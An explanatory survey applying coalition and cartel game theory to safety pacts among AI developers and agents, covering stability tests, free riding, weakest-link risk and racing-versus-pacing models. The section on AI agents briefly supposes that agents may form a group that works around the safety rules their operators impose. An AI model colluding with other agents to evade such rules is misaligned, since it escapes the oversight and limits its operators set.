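# Stability of coalitions among AI developers and AI agents under a shared safety regime

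## What is a safety coalition, and what makes one stable?

A safety coalition is a group of artificial intelligence (AI) developers, or of AI agents, that has agreed to follow the same safety rules, tests or limits on pace. The safety regime is the set of rules, tests, checks and penalties that members accept or an authority imposes on them. The testing arrangement is the part of the regime under which members evaluate models before or during development and deployment. An outsider is a developer or agent that could belong to the coalition but does not. The grand coalition is the coalition that contains every player.

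Economists studied coalitions such as cartels, customs unions and international agreements to cut pollution long before AI companies discussed pacts with one another. In *Coalition Formation*, a survey of this work, Ray and Vohra (2013) define a coalition as a group that can coordinate agreements among its members while it deals noncooperatively (without binding promises) with everybody else. They separate how a group forms from how it enforces its agreement, and study only the first, assuming that any agreement, once made, will hold. Most of the theory therefore concerns who wants to belong, and treats cheating by members who stay as a separate problem. The assumption that agreements will hold is a large one for AI, where a company can train a model in private.

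### Developers and agents as players

A company that builds models must spend money and time to meet a safety regime, and it may lose the advantage of being first to market. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe responsible development as testing systems for safety and security while they are being built, assessing their social impact before release, delaying release until there is evidence that they are safe, and abandoning projects that cannot meet the standard. Askell and colleagues concede that being first is not always an advantage, since late entrants can learn from the front-runner's research. When being first is worth little, companies have less reason to cut corners.

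A regime may also limit the pace of development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower capability development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this idea with two firms. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and one (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of institutional preparedness, advances at a fixed rate between zero and one. A leading firm that moves faster than this rate widens the gap between capability and safety. In this model, racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means holding capabilities back so that safety work can keep up.

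An AI agent is a program that pursues, over many steps, a goal that someone has delegated to it. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) models several agents in a shared environment. In each round every agent picks an action, the combined choice moves the environment to a new state, and the resulting history either satisfies an agent's goal or does not. Whoever runs such agents usually imposes the safety regime through limits on the tools they may use and the messages they may exchange, logs that a supervisor can read, and tests before deployment. Agents do not sign an agreement, so an agent belongs to a safety coalition by following the rules even when breaking them would serve its goal. Some agents may instead form a group that works around the rules.

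Game theory treats both companies and AI agents as players with preferences, where a preference is only a ranking of outcomes that fits the player's choices. A theorem about players applies to a company or an agent only to the extent that the company or agent meets the theorem's assumptions. Gutierrez and colleagues, for instance, assume that some outside mechanism makes agreements between agents binding. Companies have contracts for this, but someone would have to build such a mechanism for AI agents.

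### Gains and losses that spill over

An externality is a gain or loss that one party's decision causes for others. Within a coalition, it is the effect that one member's joining or conduct has on the other members. Suppose three developers have agreed to a common pace and one speeds up. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes how rivals must then accelerate too or lose their position, and how safety margins narrow for all of them.

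An externality between coalitions is the effect that forming or enlarging one coalition has on outsiders and other coalitions. If two developers slow down and pay for safety research whose results anyone can use, a third developer benefits without doing either. Benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden is called free riding. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists free riding as one reason safety measures that everyone favours do not happen.

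A merger among other coalitions can help or harm a coalition that stays out of it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, call the externality positive if the merger raises that coalition's worth and negative if it lowers it. Two developers that pause create a positive externality for the third. Two developers that pool their computing power and win customers with a shared safety label may create a negative one, in which case the third is hurt by staying outside.

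The public is not a player in this theory. Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians who never bought it. Such losses enter the theory only if a player cares about them, so a coalition can be stable and profitable for its members while it harms everyone else.

### Why one number per coalition is not enough

The ordinary coalition game uses a characteristic function to assign each group a single number, its worth. This works as long as groups do not affect one another. It fails for AI developers because a lone developer's worth depends on whether its rivals race or hold back.

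One way to get a single number is to assume that outsiders will do whatever hurts the coalition most. Ray and Vohra find this assumption reasonable for zero-sum games, in which one side's loss is the other's gain, but arbitrary for other games. For example, a cartel has little reason to fear that its competitors will flood the market until nobody earns anything, because they would ruin themselves too.

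The better repair is the partition function, which Thrall and Lucas introduced in 1963. A coalition structure, or partition, divides all the players into coalitions, counting a player who stands alone as a coalition of one. The partition function gives a value V(S, π) to each coalition S within each structure π that contains it. *The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games* (2013) calls the pair (S, π) an embedded coalition, and defines a game as having externalities if at least one coalition's value differs between two structures. With three players, a characteristic function has 7 entries and a partition function has 10, because each lone player now has two values, one for when the other two stand apart and one for when they stand together.

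Ray and Vohra calculate the function's values as the equilibrium payoffs when each coalition coordinates its own members' actions and competes with the others. Their simplest case is an industry whose firms choose how much to produce. Every cartel earns K/(m + 1)², where m is the number of separate cartels, counting a lone firm as one, and K depends on demand and costs. If K is 144, three separate firms earn 9 each. If two of them merge, the pair earns 16, or 8 for each partner, so both lose by merging, while the third firm's earnings rise to 16. If all three merge, they earn 36, or 12 each, which is more than they earn separately but less than the third firm earns by staying out when the other two merge.

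Ray and Vohra point out that the method is limited because outsiders affect a coalition only through how they group. The partition function does not capture a change in an outsider's conduct, say from careful to reckless development, if the grouping stays the same.

### What counts as stable

The most common test comes from a 1983 study of price cartels by d'Aspremont and others, and Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, trace how it passed into the study of climate treaties. A coalition has internal stability if no member gains by leaving, and external stability if no outsider gains by joining. For identical players it fits in two lines. Let M(s) be a member's payoff in a coalition of s players, and O(s) an outsider's payoff beside it:

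- internal stability: M(s) ≥ O(s − 1)
- external stability: O(s) ≥ M(s + 1)

The term O(s − 1) carries a hidden assumption, namely that the other members carry on together after one has left.

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), which applies Nash stability to agents built on large language models (LLMs), defines a coalition structure as Nash stable if no player would rather move to another existing coalition or stand alone. The coalition that receives the player has no say. Individual stability is weaker because it rules out only those preferred moves that leave nobody in the receiving coalition worse off. A pact that anyone may sign resembles the Nash case, and a pact whose members vote on admission resembles the individual one.

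An outcome is in the core if no group of players can do better by breaking away together. Guo and colleagues note that neither the core nor Nash stability implies the other. Players who cannot gain by moving one at a time may still gain by moving together.

A hedonic game is one in which players care only about who is in their own group. Guo and colleagues make this assumption about AI agents, reasoning that an agent's performance depends on its collaborators and not on how other teams are organised. In their worked example, three agents have scores on three skills. A group's value is the average of its best score on each skill, minus a coordination penalty that rises with size, and members split the value equally. Two agents together get 0.10 each, and all three together get 0.02 each. A lone agent gets about 0.3 by the same formula, so on these numbers the only Nash-stable structure has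 every agent working alone. Guo and colleagues also allow for language models that rank two close options inconsistently, so stability becomes probabilistic, and they tested the approach on several models.

The hedonic assumption, that each player cares only about who is in its own coalition, fits agents that divide up separate tasks. It fits much less well when teams of agents compete for the same customers. It does not fit developers at all, since staying outside a safety coalition is attractive to them only because of what the coalition does.

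A stable structure does not always exist. *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme, 2025) gives a case with three agents who can form pairs but not a group of three. Agent 1 most wants to pair with 3, agent 2 with 1, and agent 3 with 2. If 1 and 3 pair up, 2 can lure 3 away, then 1 can lure 2 away, then 3 can lure 1 away, and the cycle repeats. *A Generic Approach to Coalition Formation* (Apt and Witzel, 2007) proves that mergers and splits must end if a single consistent ranking of groupings governs them all, but rivals with separate interests have no such common ranking.

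### Three developers

Suppose there are three identical developers, A, B and C. Their payoffs are invented numbers that represent everything a company values, from profit to a lower risk of disaster. The same payoffs apply whichever two developers pair up.

| Coalition structure | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| A and B together, C outside | 5 | 5 | 8 | 18 |
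| All together | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 |

A and B gain by forming a safety coalition, and C gains more than either because it benefits from their restraint without restraining itself. The pair is stable. A's payoff would fall from 5 to 4 if it left, and C's would fall from 8 to 7 if it joined. A could also drop B and pair up with C, but its payoff would still be 5.

The grand coalition has the highest total, but whether it survives depends on what each member expects the others to do if it leaves. If C expects A and B to stay together, it leaves, because it would get 8 instead of 7. If C expects them to split up, it stays, because it would get only 4. Dividing the total differently does not help as long as the other two would stay together, because each of the three could then get 8 by leaving. Keeping them all would take 24, and the total is only 21.

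Now suppose one row changes because C uses the others' restraint to overtake them, so that when A and B are together they get 3 each and C gets 9. The pair no longer holds, because either member can leave and get 4. Leaving the grand coalition now looks better to C, since 9 beats 8, but A and B would then break up and C would end with 4 instead of the 7 it got before the change. If C looks only one step ahead, it leaves and all three finish at 4, but if it foresees the break-up, it stays. The three firms with K at 144 follow the same pattern. A firm that quits the full cartel goes from 12 to 16, until the remaining two, who earn 8 each, separate and bring everyone to 9.

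So a worse deal for the partial coalition makes the full coalition more stable, provided that its members look ahead. It also makes the full coalition harder to build. Grabisch and colleagues model agreements that grow or shrink by one country at a time. In the changed example, that process never starts, because the first two developers to sign would each drop from 4 to 3. All three staying out is Nash-stable, but it is not in the core, because the three could sign together and get 7 each.

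### What the others do after a departure

Whether C leaves depends on what A and B would do next. The delta assumption is that the remaining members stay together regardless, and the gamma assumption is that they split into single players. Both come from Hart and Kurz's 1983 work. A third approach is to work out what the remaining members would choose in their own interest after a member leaves. Ray and Vohra, who call the difficulty of predicting this response the "prediction problem", favour the third approach.

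| What A and B do after C leaves | C's payoff, first version | C's payoff, changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Stay together in any case (delta) | 8, so C leaves | 9, so C leaves |
| Split up in any case (gamma) | 4, so C stays | 4, so C stays |
| Do what then pays them best | 8, so C leaves | 4, so C stays |

The gamma assumption amounts to a threat to dissolve the coalition if any member leaves. Bonifacio and colleagues explain that a coalition that rests on the consent of all its members dissolves when one withdraws, while coalitions that the leaver never belonged to stay as they were. A treaty can include a clause that ends it when any signatory leaves. In the first version of the example, though, A and B would lose by carrying out the threat, because they would get 4 instead of 5, so C may reasonably doubt that they would do it. In the changed version, A and B want to split, so the threat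 is credible without a clause.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replace the fixed assumption with a probability. Let p be C's estimate of the chance that A and B stay together. In the first version, C expects 8p + 4(1 − p) from leaving, so it stays if p is at most three quarters. In the changed version, the limit is three fifths if C counts on the 9 without working out that the pair would break up. For larger groups, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos show that under positive externalities the grand coalition can hold if players give less and less weight to large blocs of outsiders as the number of players rises. They justify this weighting by arguing that many outsiders find it hard to coordinate. That reasoning is weaker for frontier AI developers because there are few of them. A company thinking of leaving a pact of four or five has some reason to expect the rest to stay together.

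Gutierrez and colleagues compare two tests of whether a group of software agents can break away. Under the strict test, the group must gain whatever the remaining agents do, even if they respond in ways they would never sensibly choose. Under the other, it must gain only against credible responses, which leave the responding agents no worse off than they were originally. The strict test makes groups look more stable than they are, unless the remaining agents really would punish a breakaway group even when doing so left them worse off. A designer could program an agent to do that, while a company's managers would have to explain the loss to shareholders, so the gamma assumption may be easier to arrange among agents than among developers.

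The predicted size of a stable coalition can depend entirely on the assumption about what the other members do after one leaves. Grabisch and colleagues report that climate economists typically predict stable treaties of two or three countries if they assume the other signatories carry on, but can predict a stable treaty that includes every country if they assume any departure destroys it.

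## How many developers join when outsiders also benefit?

The prediction that only two or three members will stay goes back to work on price cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry of identical firms where some form a cartel and set the price. Members produce less to push the price up, and outside firms sell as much as they profitably can at that price. Outsiders therefore always earn more than members. The economist George Stigler had noticed the problem in 1950, when he wrote that the promoter of a merger gets from other firms "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

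D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that a stable cartel of this kind always exists when the number of firms is finite. A member that leaves brings the price down, and may lose more from the lower price than it gains from selling more. One can find a stable size by starting with one firm and adding others one at a time, as long as each would gain by joining. The process ends when no outsider wants to join or when the whole industry is in. At that point no member wants to leave either, because the last firm to join gained by joining and all the firms are alike. In their worked example, three is the only stable size in any industry of four or more firms.

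Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco applied the test to pollution treaties in a 1993 paper, now included in *Coalitions and Networks*, a collection from the Italian research institute FEEM. Countries have the same temptation to stay outside a treaty as firms have to stay outside a cartel, even though a treaty's restraint helps the public and a cartel's hurts its customers. Treaties also have no court that can force a country to keep its word. The economist Scott Barrett (1994) concluded that such agreements can do little when many countries share the resource. He set out the simplest version of the argument in *The economics of international agreements* (1995), written for the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization. The same argument applies to developers if they take the place of countries.

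### Where the limit of three comes from

There are n identical developers. Each chooses an amount of restraint, q, which can stand for months of delay or money spent on testing. Every unit of restraint, whoever exercises it, is worth b to every developer. Restraint costs the developer who exercises it cq²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. If Q is everyone's restraint added together, a developer's payoff is

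bQ − cq²/2

An outsider counts only its own benefit. At restraint level q, one more unit of restraint brings it b and costs it cq, so it chooses q = b/c. A coalition of k developers counts the benefit to all its members, kb per unit, so each member chooses q = kb/c.

Now suppose one member leaves and the other k − 1 stay together. The leaver cuts its restraint from kb/c to b/c. The remaining members have one fewer beneficiary to count, so each of them cuts its restraint by b/c. Total restraint falls by 2(k − 1)b/c, and the leaver loses b for each unit of that. In return, its own costs fall from k²b²/2c to b²/2c. Dividing both sides by b²/c, staying pays if

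2(k − 1) ≥ (k² − 1)/2

Since k² − 1 is (k − 1)(k + 1), the condition for staying reduces to k ≤ 3. The loss from leaving grows linearly with the number of members, while the saving grows with its square, so members of larger coalitions gain by leaving. This limit does not depend on b, c or n. If developers care more about safety, they will restrain themselves more, but no more of them will join. At k = 3 the loss equals the saving, and Barrett assumes that a country that is indifferent will join.

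### Six developers

Let n be 6 and let b and c both be 1.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member who leaves gets | Total for all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.5 | – | 33 |
| 2 | 6 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 42 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 7.5 | 57 |
| 4 | 10 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 75 |
| 5 | 13.5 | 25.5 | 17.5 | 93 |
| 6 | 18 | – | 25.5 | 108 |

The six developers would do best together if all of them joined, with 18 each, but any one of them could then leave and get 25.5. In a pact of four, each member gets 10 and could get 11.5 by leaving. A pact of three is stable, because a member gets 7.5 whether it stays or leaves, and an outsider would drop from 11.5 to 10 by joining. If one departure ended the whole pact, all six would stay, because a leaver would fall from 18 to 5.5.

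The coalition of three raises the total from 33 to 57, about a third of the gain that full cooperation would bring. That share shrinks quickly as the number of developers grows. Three members would secure two thirds of the possible gain if there were four developers, but only about 12% if there were ten. The 12% figure matches Barrett's ten-country example, where a treaty of three raises total net benefits from 38,000 to 57,200 out of a possible 200,000. Because there are few frontier AI companies, the result is less gloomy for them than for the world's governments.

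The model does not determine which three developers will sign. Suppose one has signed and two more are deciding. If neither signs, each gets 5.5. If only one signs, it gets 6 and the other gets 7.5. If both sign, each gets 7.5, so the second gains nothing by signing. Carraro and Siniscalco note that treaty games with a stable coalition are games of chicken, in which each side wants the other to sign but would rather sign than have nobody do so. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, refusing is best whatever the others do. Several developers may all hold out, hoping that somebody else will sign, and end up with no pact.

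The stable number of three depends on this particular payoff formula. With other formulas, Barrett found stable numbers ranging from none to all, but when there were many countries, a large share signed only if full cooperation would have gained them very little. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett 1998) finds that 200 countries can sustain full cooperation on some problems, while even three cannot on others. *Global Climate Cooperation without Sanctions* (Okada 2022) attributes the pessimistic result that few countries join to the assumption that countries decide only once. It shows that sufficiently patient countries can reach full membership if joining is irreversible and members can offer payments to newcomers.

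The formula also assumes that outsiders do not react, since an outsider chooses b/c whatever the coalition does. Carraro and Siniscalco show that a coalition is much harder to sustain when outsiders undo part of its work. They found it hard to think of a country that would emit more carbon dioxide because others emitted less. AI may be different, because an outsider can pick up the customers and staff that a slower rival loses, which gives it a reason to spend more on development. A developer may also care about being ahead for its own sake, which this model leaves out.

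### Which parts of AI safety fit the model

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, define a public good as one that everyone can use and that one person's use doesn't deplete. A club good can also serve many users at once, but its owners can exclude people. Blomquist and colleagues argue that companies will spend too little on AI safety because each company pays the full cost of its safety measures but gets only part of the benefit.

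Published safety research is the clearest example of work that also benefits outsiders. Once a developer has explained how to detect a dangerous behaviour in a model, its rivals can use the method for free. If the developer shares the method only with its partners, it becomes a club good, meaning that outsiders can be excluded from the benefit. Blomquist and colleagues add that safety work and capability work overlap, so a company that publishes a safety method may be helping competitors build stronger systems. In that case, the company loses some of its competitive advantage in addition to the money it spent on the research.

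Another reason developers share public trust is that customers usually cannot judge how safe a complex AI system is, as Askell and colleagues note. People who cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one may well judge them together, so an accident at one company can drive customers away from the others or bring regulation on them all. Fewer accidents also benefit bystanders, who are not players in the game, so even a coalition of all developers would restrain itself less than the public would want.

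A company that pays for safety gets part of the return itself. Askell and colleagues list higher prices for safer products, a better reputation and fewer lawsuits. If the model includes an extra return a for each unit of a developer's own restraint, every developer raises its restraint by a/c, whether or not it is a member. All payoffs rise by the same constant, so a stable pact still has at most three members. Market rewards for safe products can therefore make the whole industry more careful without making any company more willing to join a pact.

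### When the riskiest developer sets the danger

Adding up developers' restraint makes sense for research or for the total number of minor accidents, but much less sense for a catastrophe that one careless company could cause alone. That risk depends on the developer that exercises the least restraint.

The result changes if we replace total restraint in the six-developer example with six times the lowest restraint. Payoffs under equal restraint stay the same, so six developers who each choose 6 still get 18 each. But a member who leaves and restrains itself less lowers the level for everyone, including itself. If it chooses restraint q, its payoff is 6q − q²/2, which is highest at q = 6, so it has no reason to leave. The free-riding problem disappears, and the grand coalition is stable.

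If one developer chooses no restraint, the other five get no benefit from theirs, and each loses 18 if they stay at 6. Their best response is to stop as well, which leaves everyone at zero. No developer can improve on that outcome by acting alone, so no restraint is an equilibrium, as are full restraint and every common level in between. The level the group reaches depends on whether its members trust one another, and a pact among five of the six gives its members no benefit unless the sixth also shows restraint.

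The sixth developer may care less about safety. If it values safety a sixth as much as the others do, it will choose a restraint of 1. The other five gain nothing by going further, so they will also choose 1 and get 5.5 each. If all six chose 6 instead, the five would gain 62.5 in total and the sixth would lose 12.5, so the five could afford to pay the sixth to comply.

Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, worries about the same kind of player. The model is built around known developers and fits new entrants, such as startups or rogue states, poorly. Young writes that without quick ways to bring them in and hold them to the rules, "a single defector could hijack the steering wheel". Real AI risks probably combine both cases. A pact among three of six companies can fund research that helps everybody and reduce ordinary accidents, yet do little about the worst outcome if the most reckless company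 is outside it.

### When each member makes safety work more valuable

Young's own model gives more reason for hope. In it, companies and states race towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. In every period, each developer decides whether to cooperate, how much computing power to commit, and whether to add what it learns to a common pool of knowledge. Young argues that safety has network effects, so cooperating becomes more attractive as more developers take part.

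In the payoff formula, each developer gains μ for every unit of knowledge in the pool, whether or not it has contributed. A developer that shares gains an additional φ per unit, for which Young suggests a small value, such as 0.1. Contributions to the pool add up, so a rival's sharing increases what a developer gains from its own sharing only through φ. The network effect therefore depends on the small part of the benefit that outsiders do not get. The rest is an ordinary public good, which outsiders enjoy without contributing.

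Young's main theorem gives three conditions under which all developers can cooperate in every period. Verification must be affordable, the fear of rivals' progress (written ξ) must be strong enough to make punishment credible, and the network effect must outweigh that fear. The second and third conditions together require a developer to gain more from shared knowledge than from its private advances. The proof uses these two gains as the payoffs to cooperating and defecting, so no developer is tempted to defect when the conditions hold. The theorem is therefore little help in the harder case where a developer would gain by defecting. The proof is also only a sketch, and it relies on a result that requires everyone to see every defection, although Young assumes that audits catch only 80% of them.

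Network effects can still enlarge a coalition if they are strong enough. In the six-developer example, if members get an extra benefit for each fellow member, perhaps through testing tools that they keep to themselves, staying in a coalition of k is worthwhile when that benefit is at least (k − 3)/2 per fellow member. This is 0.5 for a coalition of four, 1 for five and 1.5 for all six. If outsiders benefit as well, each new member must make everyone's restraint more valuable, by about 7% for the fourth member, 14% for the fifth and 19% for the sixth. These requirements are hard to meet for companies whose safety research already overlaps.

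### Unequal developers

AI companies differ in size, funding and how much they would lose from a disaster. Barrett expected differences between countries to make it easier to see how a treaty forms, because those with the most to gain would join first. He also warned that several stable coalitions may then exist. Carraro and Siniscalco similarly expected large countries that heavily affect the environment to be the most likely to commit.

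Differences also shrink the coalition. Suppose developers value safety differently but face the same costs, the coalition maximises its members' total payoff, and no money changes hands. Repeating the earlier calculation for a member whose stake is b, in a coalition of s developers where the others' stakes add up to R, staying pays if

(s − 1)b² ≥ R²/2

A pair is stable only if the smaller stake is at least 71% of the larger one. A group of three is stable only if each member's stake is at least the average of the other two, which requires all three to be equal. Even a small difference therefore reduces the stable coalition from three to two. The developer with the smallest stake leaves because the coalition commits it to more restraint than it thinks worthwhile. For example, with stakes of 1 and 0.5 and c equal to 1, acting together instead of alone raises the keener developer's payoff from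 1 to 1.875 but lowers the other's from 0.625 to 0.375. The keener developer could pay the other to stay, or the pact could require less restraint from the less keen one.

A company with a large enough stake will do much of the safety work whether or not anyone joins it. Blomquist and colleagues, writing about states, use the term "privileged group" for players with enough resources and enough to gain to supply a public good on their own. They warn that great powers acting alone may also provoke more racing. Similarly, a dominant AI company that sets its own safety standards could help its rivals by publishing research but also alarm them with its lead.

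### When outsiders lose

The coalition described so far benefits outsiders. Currarini's *Stable Organizations with Externalities* (2002) credits Sang-Seung Yi's work of 1997 and 2000 with showing that these problems can usefully be sorted by whether coalitions help or harm outsiders. Coalitions that help outsiders, such as those that provide public goods, have trouble keeping members. Coalitions that harm outsiders, such as trade areas, do not have this trouble if the remaining members stay together when one leaves, because the leaver then faces a united group. If the remaining members would split up instead, leaving is more attractive in a trade area than in a public-good coalition.

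Yi (1998), in *Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains*, studies firms that pool their assets so that every member's costs fall as the venture grows. One of Yi's examples can be worked by hand. Suppose there are four firms, the price falls one for one with total output, and the highest price anyone would pay is initially 10 above unit cost. Each firm's unit cost falls by 1 for each member of its venture, including itself. If all four stay separate, they earn 4.84 each. If three join forces, they earn 9 each and the fourth earns 1. If all four join, they earn 7.84 each. The fourth firm therefore has a strong incentive to join, but the other three do better by keeping it out.

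Yi finds that the whole industry ends up in one venture when anyone may join, but often does not when members must consent. A safety coalition could face the same choice between open admission and consent if it pooled computing power or ran a certification scheme that customers insisted on. Free riding would then no longer be a worry, but members might use the pact to shut out a competitor, and the company they refused could be the one whose systems most needed testing.

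Pooled safety research is closer to the public-good case, because outsiders tend to learn the findings. In *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* (1998), Yi finds that when firms learn much from one another's research, an industry-wide coalition is best for society but rarely an equilibrium, whether or not members can refuse entry. Total research is still higher when members can refuse entry than when anyone can join.

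A safety coalition can influence how much outsiders benefit by deciding which of its safety methods to share. If it publishes all of them, outsiders have little reason to join. Reserving them for members makes joining worthwhile, but any company that still stays out has to build its models without them. If the overall danger depends on the riskiest developer, withholding the methods from that company raises the risk for members too.

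## When do rival developers hold back without being forced to?

Developers sign a pact once, but they choose every month how fast to work and how many precautions to take, and they watch one another as they choose. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this rivalry as a race among teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it is indifferent to 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses s = μ/(en), or total safety if that exceeds 1. With μ and e both at 1,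 the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If every team can see every capability, the risk with two teams rises to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. In the model, each team chooses only once, so no team can respond to another's restraint with its own.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In the two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, each firm can respond to the other. The safety threshold advances at a rate g, on a scale where full speed is 1, and there is no danger while both firms are at or below it. Otherwise, the risk of disaster depends on how far the more capable firm is past the threshold, and it never falls as that distance grows. A pause therefore ends the danger only when the threshold catches up with that firm. A disaster wipes out both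 firms' future profits.

A firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability A′, earns at each moment

exp(αA − βA′), with α > β > 0

In this model, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profit at a rate r, which must exceed α − β. Development costs nothing, so a firm slows down only to avoid disaster or to influence its rival.

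The racing strategy is to always go at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on where the firms stand. Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then move along it at speed g. If they are a little above it, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are far above it, they race. A firm that is behind races to catch up. A firm that is ahead races forever if that is better for it. Otherwise, it lets its rival catch up, sometimes after first extending its lead.

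Suppose two level firms stand on the threshold. If they pace forever, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no danger. For each unit of profit they earn at the start, the whole future is worth

P = 1/(r − g(α − β))

If both race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster may end them. With a constant risk λ above the threshold, the future is worth

R = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

When the risk grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the effective hazard, the constant risk that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly as much. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

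effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing. The condition is necessary because either firm can secure at least R by racing forever, whatever the other does. It is also sufficient, because a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to do the same. At moderate risk, one arrangement that works is for both firms to pace until either departs from the agreed path, after which both race forever.

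Take α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and g = 0.5, and let the unit of time be a year. The effective hazard must then be at least 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, which is roughly a 10% chance of disaster in a year of racing. The racing strategy has its own limit, (1 − g)α, which is 0.15 here. It comes from the choice of a leader whose rival never slows down. By pacing, the leader gives up growth of (1 − g)α and gets no restraint in return, so it slows only if the danger is greater than that. With r at 0.25, the payoffs per unit of starting profit are:

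| Effective hazard | Both pace | Both race | Leader paces, rival races* | Which strategy is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.67 | 10.00 | 5.00 | Only racing |
| 0.12 | 6.67 | 5.88 | 5.00 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.20 | 6.67 | 4.00 | 5.00 | Only pacing |

*For a leader so far ahead that its rival never catches up.

At 0.05, both firms do better by racing, even after allowing for disaster, so they have no reason to want a pact. The model leaves out the people who would want one. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms gave some weight to the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

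At 0.12, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with other parameters, of a firm that is at the threshold, slightly ahead of a rival that always races. The firm gets 0.3396 per unit of starting profit if it paces until the rival draws level and then races, but 0.3448 if it races from the start, because the safe interval is too short to make up for the lost lead.

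At 0.20, a firm that was ahead would slow down even if its rival never did, so a plan to race in every situation is no longer believable. Two firms that are level may still race, because if only one slows down, the other's racing keeps the danger just as high.

Whether firms pause also depends on where they start. The formulas imply that firms that are level but already above the threshold, with a constant risk of 0.12, pause only if safety can catch up within about seven months. Otherwise they race forever. At a risk of 0.20, they are willing to wait about two years. Firms that start negotiating late may therefore no longer benefit from a pause, even if they would have paced from the beginning.

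Faster safety progress (a higher g) makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the lowest hazard that supports pacing falls from 0.10 to 0.05. Patience also helps when risk grows with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the greater danger later in the race. In the model the firms cannot influence g, but in reality they pay for much of the safety research themselves, and each has a reason to leave that cost to the others.

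The stable agreement that is best for the firms is not always the safest. When r + λ is below α and the risk is in the range where both strategies are equilibria, Fudenberg and Koh construct an agreement in which the firms take turns, one racing while the other waits. Each firm earns more than it would by pacing, but both face a risk of disaster that pacing would avoid. The numbers above do not meet this condition, since r alone is 0.25 and the risk is at least 0.10.

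### When a firm can hide its progress

In the basic model, each firm sees the other's capability immediately. But AI companies often have stronger models in-house than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag L between building a model and releasing it, and a rival learns of the model only on release. A firm that secretly races builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it cannot close the gap, so the threat to race in response is a weaker deterrent.

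With the same numbers as before, the longest lag that pacing can survive depends heavily on the danger:

| Constant risk above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | None |
| 0.105 | About 8 months |
| 0.11 | About 17 months |
| 0.12 | About 3.2 years |
| 0.15 or more | Any |

Secrecy undermines pacing most when the firms are only slightly better off pacing than racing. At a risk of 0.15 or more, the danger created by a secret lead outweighs its benefit, so pacing can hold however long the lag is. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium at every level of risk once there is a lag, so high risk makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

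This version assumes, doubtfully, that an unreleased model earns nothing and endangers nobody. A company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, which would make a secret lead more valuable, and the model can cause harm before release. The lags in the table illustrate how the theoretical model works and are not estimates of how much secrecy a real pact could withstand.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms may gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by giving an outside evaluator access, though it remains unclear whether a pact can secure enough monitoring. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that more information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by cutting its own precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also use the information to punish a firm that speeds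 up, which gives each firm a reason not to.

### Several developers competing for one prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models any number of firms rather than two. It covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides once what share of its computing power to put into capability research throughout this period. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest serves customers. Slower capability research gives safety research more time, so developers know more about safety when they reach each level of capability.

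A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of them all. If none happens, every developer has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize Π, commercial leadership. A developer's payoff is

exp(−H) × exp(−rT) × (Πp + B)

where H is the danger that the whole industry accumulates, T is the month when the developer finishes and p is its chance of the prize. The contest sensitivity κ governs how much speed affects p. Each month of head start over a rival multiplies a developer's odds against that rival by exp(κ).

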